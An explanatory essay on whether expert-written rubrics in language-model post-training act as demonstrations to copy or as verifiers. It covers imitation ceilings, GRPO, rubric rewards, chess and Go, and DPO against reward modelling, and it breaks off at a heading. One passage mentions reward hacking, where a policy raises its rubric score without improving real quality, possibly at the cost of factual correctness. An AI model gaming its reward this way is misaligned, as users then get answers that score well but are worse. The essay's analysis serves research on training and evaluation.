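# Do expert-written rubrics act as demonstrations or as verifiers? Imitation ceilings and learning from evaluation

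## Copying experts, learning from scores, and where rubrics fit

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer requests well, and experts give most of their help at this stage. For instance, a physician can write a good reply to a patient's question, and the developer trains the model to produce replies like it. Or the physician can help build something that scores replies, and the developer trains the model to produce replies that score well.

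Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text produced so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

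A demonstration is an expert's answer that the policy is meant to reproduce. An evaluator is anything that scores the policy's own answers, such as the result of a chess game, a reward model (a network trained to predict people's preferences), or a second language model that grades. Much of the literature uses "verifier" for any grader, but here it means an evaluator that reliably distinguishes good answers from bad ones, including answers the evaluator's maker could not have written.

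Rubrics are a fairly recent kind of evaluator for open-ended work, where no program can check the result. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* doesn't trace them to a single paper. Researchers were already using language models to grade answers, and their grading instructions grew more detailed until each prompt had its own checklist. Experts write these checklists or supply the material for them, and it is not obvious whether a policy trained with them is copying the experts or learning from a test on which it can outscore them.

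### The two training objectives

Behavior cloning means training the policy to give high probability to demonstrations. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y^*$ an expert's answer to it, $D$ the collection of such pairs, $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives to the expert's answer. For language models the usual name is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Since the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, training amounts to raising the probability of each next token in the expert's text, given the tokens before it.

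This formula doesn't depend on how good $y^*$ is, so training pushes the model toward an expert's mistakes as strongly as toward the expert's best sentences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that maximizing likelihood is equivalent to minimizing a measure of distance between the distribution of the data and that of the policy. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the optimal policy gives every answer the same probability the experts would, so its average quality equals theirs.

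Reinforcement learning has a different objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

Here the policy generates the answer $y$, and $R(x,y)$ is the evaluator's score for it. No expert answer is involved unless $R$ contains one.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, describes SFT and reinforcement learning in the same terms. In both methods, each training step changes the parameters to make some text more or less probable, by an amount that depends on a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a human-selected set and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the text and the coefficient depends on the score, so it can be negative.

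Learning from scores can include some copying when the evaluator contains the expert's answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, considers a model that writes out its reasoning and then earns a reward equal to the log-probability it gives to a known reference answer. One part of that objective's gradient is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reasoning, and the other is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, which trains the model to copy it.

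Learning from scores also has a drawback that copying does not. The policy learns only from answers it produces, so if it is very unlikely to produce good ones at the start, there is nothing to reinforce. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the majority vote among several sampled answers more accurate, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of the samples was right. The paper interprets this as the model more often giving right answers it could already reach, without gaining new basic abilities. The result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters in early 2024, and the paper suggests that its narrow set of questions and simple sampling method may be partly responsible.

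The same paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the rubric training in the cases that follow. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and the evaluator scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result, called the advantage, to every token of the answer. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) omits the division. Both versions use only the score differences within a group, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt whose answers all score the same. This is called saturation and is covered in its own section below.

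### Rubrics as a reward

A per-item rubric is a weighted list of pass-or-fail criteria written for one prompt. A language model, the judge, reads the policy's answer and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn those decisions into a single reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Gunjal and colleagues also tried handing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which avoids fixed numerical weights but makes the reward harder to take apart.

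Many rubrics also list faults, and a fault needs different treatment. Gunjal and colleagues reword it as a virtue ("avoids misinformation"), so the formula stays as it is. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the negative weights and give credit when the answer avoids the fault:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\,c_j \;+\; \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

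*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead subtracts points for faults and divides by the total positive weight alone. Suppose a rubric has ten points for good features and one fault at minus two. An answer that earns six points and commits the fault gets 6/12, or 0.50, under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, and (6 − 2)/10, or 0.40, under this one. An empty answer gets 0.17 and 0, respectively. For any one prompt, each score is a linear rescaling of the other, so GRPO with its division step computes identical advantages from both, unless an implementation sets negative totals to zero. The choice matters mainly when comparing scores across papers.

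The content of the criteria matters much more. The table below condenses a rubric published by Gunjal and colleagues for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man should get in the first four hours. His blood is severely acidic, with a base deficit of 40 mEq/L, a measure of how far it is from its normal balance. The labels in the last column are not in the original.

| Criterion | Weight | Kind |
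|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | answer-stating |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | answer-stating |
| Explains that treatment starts with a partial correction, for safety | 4 | in between |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 gives 780 mEq | 3 | answer-stating |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately in the explanation | 3 | property |
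| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 2 | answer-stating |
| Leaves out the risks of correcting too fast | −1 | property |

An answer-stating criterion contains the expert's conclusion, such as the 150 mEq dose, while a property criterion names a quality that many different answers could have. If a physician has good reasons to start with 100 mEq and explains them well, the answer still fails the dose criterion and loses five points, scoring 18/23, or about 0.78. But an explanation better than anything the rubric's author had in mind would pass the criterion on patient data. At least 15 of this rubric's 22 positive points go to answer-stating criteria, and someone who had read only the rubric could write most of the answer. This is unsurprising because a language model generated the rubric from a reference answer, which is written by an expert or a stronger model and serves as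 the standard.

Criteria that state the answer do not necessarily teach a policy to copy, though. Gunjal and colleagues point out that checking a mathematical result against a known solution is a special case of their formula, with a single criterion of weight one. That criterion states the answer outright, but it works as an excellent verifier because only one result is right and the policy may reach it by any route. A policy can even learn to answer such questions correctly more often than the person who compiled the key would under exam conditions. Problems arise when the stated answer is wrong or is only one of several defensible choices.

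Several of the cases use HealthBench as a benchmark. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 weighted criteria written by 262 physicians.

### An expert who can name ten qualities and achieve six

The two objectives can differ greatly. Suppose an expert can name ten equally important qualities of a good answer to some kind of question, but achieves only six in any one answer because time runs short or one point crowds out another. Which six varies from answer to answer.

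A developer who trains a policy to imitate thousands of these answers gets, at best, a policy whose answers also have six of the ten qualities and score 0.6. More demonstrations make the imitation more accurate but don't raise the score above 0.6.

Suppose the expert now writes the ten qualities down as a rubric, and the developer trains the same cloned policy against it. The policy's answers vary a little. In a group of four, say, one answer has five of the qualities, two have six, and one has seven. The average score is 0.6, and subtracting it from each score gives −0.1, 0, 0 and +0.1. Training then makes the answer with seven qualities more probable. Once seven is typical, an answer needs eight to score above the average. This can continue until the policy writes an answer with all ten qualities, which scores 1.0, even though the expert has only described such an answer and never written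 one.

It may not get that far. Two of the qualities may be incompatible, as thoroughness and brevity sometimes are. The policy may never produce one of them, which leaves nothing to reinforce. The judge also has to recognize each quality when it is present and not credit it when it is absent.

A rubric can also omit a quality that the expert did not think to name. Two answers that match on the ten listed qualities get the same score whether or not they have an eleventh, so training on the rubric does not encourage it, and will tend to push it out if it competes with the ten for space. If the expert's answers have the eleventh quality nine times out of ten, purely from habit, a faithful copy will have it just as often, even if nobody has put it into words. Counting all eleven qualities, the copy averages 6.9 and the fully optimized policy at least 10, but the higher count may not mean better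 answers if the unnamed quality is, for example, factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a rubric score remains a proxy for quality. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without a matching rise in the quality it stands for.

### Three gaps under one name

The example depends on the expert being better at describing what a good answer contains than at writing one. Researchers call this sort of difference a generation-verification gap, but they use the phrase for at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

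The expert in the example can recognize better work than they can produce. Zheng and colleagues measured something close to this gap, which is rarely done. They built a benchmark of Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria written by physicians, and asked physicians from top-tier hospitals to answer 285 of the cases. A separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average an answer met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, about 34%, and half of the answers met nine or fewer. So physicians as a group can list far more than one of them puts into a single answer. It is hard to say how much of this difference is due to ability. The physicians who answered had not written the criteria, and the benchmark kept only cases on which language models had scored 50% or less. A busy physician may also leave out points that seem too obvious to mention.

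A model can have a gap of its own, between judging and producing. Motwani and colleagues define it precisely. Let $Q$ be the quality of an answer by some outside standard. The model's generative ability $\bar G$ is the expected quality of a single answer. Its self-verification ability $\bar V^{(N)}$ is the expected quality of the answer it picks as best from $N$ of its own. The model has a gap if, for some $N$,

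$$\bar V^{(N)} - \bar G > 0$$

If four answers have qualities 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, a model that reliably picks the best one gets 0.7, a gap of 0.2 over the average of 0.5. A model that picks at random has no gap on average. The gap can exist without an expert. Motwani and colleagues found a positive gap in short fiction, which a later section covers. When a separate, stronger model does the judging, as in much rubric training, the policy can improve even if it judges its own work poorly.

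Swamy and colleagues study the learning-theoretic gap, the difference in how much data it takes to learn a scorer and a policy. A common procedure trains a reward model on human preferences, then uses it to train the policy by reinforcement learning. The reward model cannot add any information to the preferences. Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions, including reward models and policies that can represent equivalent sets of functions, this procedure leads to the same policy as fitting the preferences directly, although in practice it usually leads to a better one.

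Their explanation is that for many tasks a good scorer is simpler than a good policy, so it takes fewer examples to learn. In a maze, for example, scoring a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while acting well requires knowing the right direction at every square. Once the scorer has been learned, reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that do well by some simple scorer, a much smaller set than all policies.

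If this account is right, the advantage should vanish where scoring is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries by replacing human-style preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words of a human reference summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. Such a scorer has to contain the reference summaries, and anyone who has those could copy them. With ROUGE-L, the extra round of training on the reward model's scores brought no improvement. The advantage also nearly disappeared for summaries only two words long, where there is little to plan. Both results fit the explanation, though they don't prove it.

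The ROUGE-L result is directly relevant to rubrics, because a rubric made up entirely of criteria that state the answer is close to a lookup table and leaves little gap for training to exploit. The analogy is loose in one respect, since Swamy and colleagues are concerned with scorers that a model learns from data, whereas a rubric is written by an expert and applied by a judge that can already read.

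### Writing the criteria before the answers exist

Experts can't produce a rubric just by recognizing good answers, the skill usually contrasted with writing them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) notes that most methods construct rubrics independently of the policy's training and typically keep them fixed. A rubric's author therefore has to predict what good and bad answers will look like, which is harder than telling them apart after reading them.

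In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners build graders for a language model's output. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people cannot completely settle their criteria before judging any outputs, though nine people working on one task is thin support for so strong a conclusion.

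In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) had experts in nutrition and in mathematics teaching write criteria from the prompt alone and then again after seeing outputs. The criteria drifted, and experts added new ones in response to errors they saw. But they often wrote their fact-based criteria before seeing any output. Experts seem able to foresee much of what a good answer should contain, but the specific errors a model will make are harder to foresee. Gunjal and colleagues make a similar point about why useful fault criteria are difficult to generate.

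Training makes this worse because the policy changes. A rubric that covers the untrained model's answers may miss faults that appear only after a few hundred steps of optimization. *RARE* (2026) describes several newer methods that revise criteria during training based on the policy's recent answers, and its own method replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between those answers. A language model usually does the revising in such methods, so the expert's foresight matters less and the expert contributes less to the rubric.

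None of this settles whether rubrics act as demonstrations or as verifiers. If they act mainly as demonstrations, the trained policy should level off near the quality of the expert's own answers, or of the reference answers behind the rubric. If they act as verifiers, the policy should be able to exceed that level, and people or judges who aren't using the rubric should agree that it has. The first outcome should be more likely when criteria state the answer, and the second when they describe a property of a good answer. To test this, we ask of each case what the experts supplied, what stopped the trained model from improving further, and how much of the improvement depended on judging being easier than writing.

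## Chess and Go: what copying players can reach and what learning from results can reach

Chess and Go make good first cases because skill in them is easy to measure. A rating depends only on results against other players, so anyone can compare a trained program with the people it learned from. Researchers have also trained some programs to copy human moves and others purely on wins and losses.

### What a guarantee for copying promises

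Theorists usually state what behavior cloning can achieve as a limit on the copy's shortfall. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total score a policy earns over a task, $\pi^*$ the expert and $\hat\pi$ the copy. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives the general form:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le C(H)\cdot\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how badly the copy predicts the expert's actions in situations from the expert's own demonstrations, $H$ is the number of steps in the task, and $C(H)$ reflects how fast errors build up. Better training shrinks $\varepsilon$, but at best the inequality guarantees a shortfall of zero, meaning that the copy does no worse than the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that $\pi^*$ is an arbitrary policy, which they do not assume to be optimal. If the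 expert is a weak chess player, even a perfect guarantee ensures only that the copy plays no worse than that player.

A copy that is close to the expert can't be much worse than the expert, or much better. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures closeness with the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the copy's average is at least the expert's average minus this distance. This inequality only limits how much worse the copy can be, but the distance is symmetric, so the same argument also limits how much better it can be.

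Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version for several experts. Suppose $k$ experts are equally likely to have answered any given prompt. A perfect copy then behaves as if it picked one of them at random each time, and its average quality is

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

where $R(f_i)$ is the average quality of expert $i$. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the copy can't beat the best expert. This is the imitation ceiling in its exact form. It assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every prompt, and that the policy samples its answers with exactly the probabilities it learned. Dropping either assumption can let a copy through the ceiling.

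### How errors compound, and when they need not

Real copies often do worse than the ceiling, especially on long tasks. Suppose a copy departs from the expert's choice 1% of the time in positions the expert would reach. If one mistake didn't make others more likely, a 40-step task would contain 0.4 mistakes on average. But a mistake can lead to a position the expert never reached, where the copy has no example to imitate and is likely to make another mistake.

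Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple calculation of the damage. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the copy is completely lost from then on, it forfeits the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \le \min\{H,\; H^2\varepsilon\}$$

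With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the copy loses about 7 of 40 steps on average and about 25 when there are 80, so doubling the length multiplies the loss by about three and a half.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the imitator's shortfall from the expert that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The current policy acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the policy reached, and the policy trains again on all the answers collected so far. If the expert could recover from any one mistake with little loss, the shortfall grows only in proportion to the task's length. DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time, and it does not raise the ceiling, because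 the policy is learning to recover the way the expert would.

Compounding looked like bad news for language models, whose answers can run to thousands of tokens. Foster and colleagues showed that it is avoidable under certain conditions. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is what supervised fine-tuning uses. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and the model is able to represent that expert exactly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

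$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total score, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model could represent. The length $H$ does not appear. It can come back in through $R$, if every step earns points, or through $|\Pi|$, if the model needs a separate rule for each step. A transformer uses the same parameters at every step, so the second problem need not arise.

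The proof is based on whole games instead of single moves. The copy and the expert play identically until the copy first departs from the expert, so the chance of a departure is the same whether it is measured over the copy's games or the expert's. The copy loses at most $R$ in a game where it departs, and training with the logarithmic loss makes such games rarer as the number of demonstrations grows. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow with length. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

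Rohatgi and colleagues proved that when the model cannot represent the expert, errors again amplify with length, and no objective that sums losses token by token can fully prevent this. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also found in experiments that errors depended strongly on length when the copy could not represent its expert. A physician who examined the patient is such an expert, because the model sees only the written case. The problem is worse in robotics. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that errors in continuous control can compound exponentially, and that changing the learning procedure doesn't prevent this.

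Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the policy trains on the situations its own actions lead to. This is an advantage of rubrics over demonstrations, but it affects how close a policy gets to the ceiling, not whether it can exceed it.

### A copy that outplays its sources

Zhang and colleagues trained three small transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The first model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The models had no access to a board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

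The researchers varied the sampling temperature from 0.001 to 1.5. Temperature controls how strongly a model favors its most likely options. Programs usually raise each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the model samples with the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it nearly always plays its top choice.

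At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at all.

A small example shows how this can happen. Five players face the same position, which has one good move. Each plays it 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake, different for each player. A model that faithfully copies all five gives the good move a probability of 0.40 and each of the five mistakes 0.12. At a temperature of 1, it plays the good move 40% of the time, as often as the players do. This rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 99% at 0.2, and at 0.001 the model plays the good move practically always.

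The improvement comes from pooling the players. A low-temperature copy of any one of them would always play the mistake that player makes 60% of the time. If all five shared the same mistake, the pooled copy would also play it every time and do worse than any of them. The players' errors therefore have to differ enough that the right move is the most common one. Zhang and colleagues prove that a copy outperforms its best source at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always playing the most common move would also outperform that source.

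In real games, the gain was concentrated in a few positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. It also raised the share of positions where the model chose Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6% to 29.6%. This is roughly what one would expect if weak players usually play sensibly and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

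Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In positions common enough to compare, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their choice of move than those in the lower-rated groups. They suggest that one can think of a 1000-rated player as a noisy 1500-rated player, but not of a 1500-rated player as a noisy 2000-rated one, presumably because stronger players share more of their remaining errors. This explanation is plausible but not well established. The comparison leaves out most of the middlegame, where almost every position is unique. The two successful models also stopped at about the same level, so a network this small, playing without a board, may not get much beyond 1500 whatever human games it learns from.

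It is also unclear how well the vote works for open-ended writing. Many chess players choose the same move because a position offers only a few dozen, but two physicians almost never write the same reply. Sampling at low temperature favors the most common next word at each point, and those words may not form the best reply, or even one that most physicians would endorse. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures helped language models answer reading-comprehension questions, but those answers are short and have a known correct form.

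### Three ways to get more out of a group than its best member has

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model that copies its sources can outperform all of them. The paper tests each one with simulated experts that write paragraphs about invented people and places, so that a pretrained model could not have already learned the facts.

The chess result is an example of skill denoising, in which independent errors cancel out. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but stayed close to the experts' level at a temperature of 1.

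Skill selection works even when the non-experts all share the same misconception and a majority vote would give the wrong answer. It requires people to write mostly about what they know, as lawyers comment on the law more than other people do. An expert who knows more about a prompt is then more likely to have answered it, so the ceiling's assumption that every expert is equally likely to have answered no longer holds. With enough specialists who kept to their subjects, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

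Skill generalization means answering questions that no single expert could answer, by combining what different experts know. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows who governs that place, the model might work out who governs the person's birthplace. Skill generalization was much harder to achieve. After training on 80,000 examples of such combinations, each within one expert's knowledge, a model got 34% of the combinations across experts right, against 20% for a simple statistical guess. Wording the facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it above 60%, but Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the task back into skill selection, since some expert knows each fact.

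These results put the practical limit of copying closer to what the group knows collectively than to what its best member can do. Rubrics that pool several experts' judgments may benefit in the same way. Beating the average expert, or even the best one, is therefore weak evidence that training a policy on a rubric achieves more than imitation, because cloning many experts and sampling at a low temperature might have done as well. The cloned policy is the fairer baseline.

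Still, all three mechanisms use knowledge already present in some source. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise; the evidence for that ability comes from Go.

### AlphaGo started from human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), by Silver, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player on the full-sized board. AlphaGo won all five games against Fan Hui, the European champion.

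AlphaGo learned first by copying human players and then from the results of its own games. Its developers trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted 57.0% of the human moves in games it had not seen. They then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself. A win scored +1 and a loss −1, and training made the moves from won games more probable and those from lost games less probable. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the original, so learning from results had improved its play beyond what imitation alone had achieved.

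The human moves remained useful, however. AlphaGo chooses its moves by a tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The network trained to imitate human players was better at suggesting moves for this search to explore than the network trained on results, even though the latter was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

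### AlphaGo Zero started from nothing

A year later, the same company dropped the human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Its single network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, along with a prediction $v$ of who will win. In every position, a search uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations and produces its own move probabilities, $\mathbf{q}$, which are usually much better than the network's. The program picks its move from these and plays the game to the end, with result $z$. Training then minimizes

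$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \mathbf{q}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the network to predict the winner, and the last keeps the parameters $\theta$ small. The middle term is essentially behavior cloning, with the search as the demonstrator. Copying imposes a fixed ceiling only if the demonstrator doesn't improve. AlphaGo Zero became far stronger than any human because its demonstrator kept improving. As the network learns to play more like the search, a search that uses the new network plays better still, and the results of finished games correct the network's predictions of the winner.

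After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 to 0.

To find out what the human games were worth, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves. They then tested the networks on professional games that none of them had trained on:

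| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting what a professional would play. It also played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The self-taught networks were better at predicting who would win as well. (One sentence in the paper has this the other way round, against the paper's own figures.)

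The first column can be read as the score on a rubric with a single answer-stating criterion for each position, "plays the move that the professional played". That rubric scores the weaker player higher. The criterion had worked well among networks trained on human games. In the 2016 work, small gains in predicting human moves came with large gains in playing strength. It stopped working as a measure of skill once a player could find better moves than the professionals. If a rubric consists of an expert's conclusions, its scores could fail in the same way, and they would look reliable up to the expert's level.

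The comparison is not entirely fair to human data, because the human-trained network learned from the games of amateurs, who were well below the professional level. A program that starts from human games can also go well beyond them. AlphaGo Master, another version, started from human data and then learned from results by the same method as AlphaGo Zero. It won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss. The final AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 to 11, but Master also used hand-designed features, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games. Both programs had an evaluator that could detect improvements on human play.

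With that evaluator, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to favor variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, a simple capturing pattern that human beginners learn early, so it evidently did not learn Go in the order people do.

The method also worked beyond Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a similar algorithm, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi without giving it any further knowledge of either game. Zhang and colleagues describe AlphaZero as far stronger at chess than earlier champion engines such as Stockfish. Their own models, which learned chess by copying, reached about the level of Stockfish's weakest setting.

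### What made the evaluator in Go special

Silver and colleagues list everything about Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method, the grid layout of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. None of this is advice on how to play well. They chose a scoring method that a program can always apply, because the usual human methods are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries.

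The people who supplied the evaluator did not need to be good at Go. A beginner who knows the scoring rules can tell who won a game even when the players are far too strong for the beginner to understand their moves, and judging gets no harder as the players improve. Whoever writes a medical rubric, however, has to know medicine to write the criteria, and an answer that goes beyond the writer's knowledge may get no credit for doing so.

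Self-play also keeps the score informative. AlphaGo Zero always plays an opponent about as good as itself, so it can still win more games by improving. A rubric has a maximum score, so answers eventually reach it and further improvement earns nothing, unless somebody writes harder criteria or has a judge compare answers with one another.

The same rules scored all 29 million games of the 40-day run. Per-item rubrics need new criteria for each prompt, which limits how much a policy can practice on expert-written criteria and gives developers a reason to have language models write the criteria instead.

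Training with a rubric keeps some of what worked in Go. The policy can still try things that no expert has demonstrated, and property criteria can reward them. A rubric also gives more detailed feedback than a single win or loss, since it shows which parts of an answer earned points.

Training on a rubric lacks a final result to check the criteria against. AlphaGo Zero also relied on a fallible evaluation, its network's prediction of who was winning. That prediction could be badly wrong about a position, but the program then played the game to the end, and training used the actual result to correct the prediction. A physician's criterion about a starting dose is likewise a prediction of what will turn out well for the patient. Training on the rubric never includes what happened to the patient, so if the criterion is wrong, the policy keeps earning points for the wrong dose.

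## Summaries and instruction following: the same supervision used as answers and as scores

In Go, the rules determine who won any finished game, so each new game gave the program information that human games did not contain. Developers of language models often lack such rules and have only a fixed set of human judgments. They can train the policy on these judgments directly, or use them to build a scorer and train the policy against it. Comparing the two methods shows whether scoring helps even when it adds no new information.

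### A detour that should not help

Swamy and colleagues study this choice for preference data, where each item is a prompt and two answers, one of which a person preferred. The direct route is usually direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The indirect route is to train a reward model on the comparisons, sample new answers from the policy, and train the policy on the reward model's scores for those answers.

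In theory, the indirect route can only lose information about human preferences, because processing data cannot add information about whatever produced the data. This is the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. The reward model depends only on the comparisons and on a pretrained model that DPO also uses. The policy's new answers contain no human judgments, and their scores reflect only what the reward model learned from the original comparisons.

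Swamy and colleagues' proof that the two routes can lead to the same policy assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The indirect route first finds the reward model $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. It then looks for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. If any policy is allowed, the solution is

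$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp r(x,y')}$$

The direct route uses the policy as its own reward model by setting $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x)$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ then becomes $\pi(y_1\mid x)/(\pi(y_1\mid x)+\pi(y_2\mid x))$, and training finds the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable.

Suppose the available reward models are exactly the logarithms of the available policies. Both routes then search the same set of functions for the best fit to the same data, so the best reward model is $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the direct route finds. In the formula for $\pi_r$, the exponential cancels the logarithm and the denominator equals 1, so reinforcement learning also returns $\hat\pi$.

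For example, if people prefer answer A to answer B in three out of four comparisons, the reward model gives A a reward $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ higher than B's, because $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75. Reinforcement learning then makes A three times as probable as B. The direct method reaches the same ratio in one step.

The theorem holds for any amount of data, but it requires both stages to find the exact optimum. Developers usually also penalize the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. In that case, the available policies must include the best policy of all. (Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for self-play against demonstrations, which the section on paper writing covers.)

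*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) points out that such conditions often fail, for instance when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. It also shows that when the available policies are too limited, the indirect route still finds the best of them, while DPO may not. But developers often start the reward model from the same weights as the policy and give it a new final layer. One would then expect the two routes to give similar results.

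### The detour helps anyway

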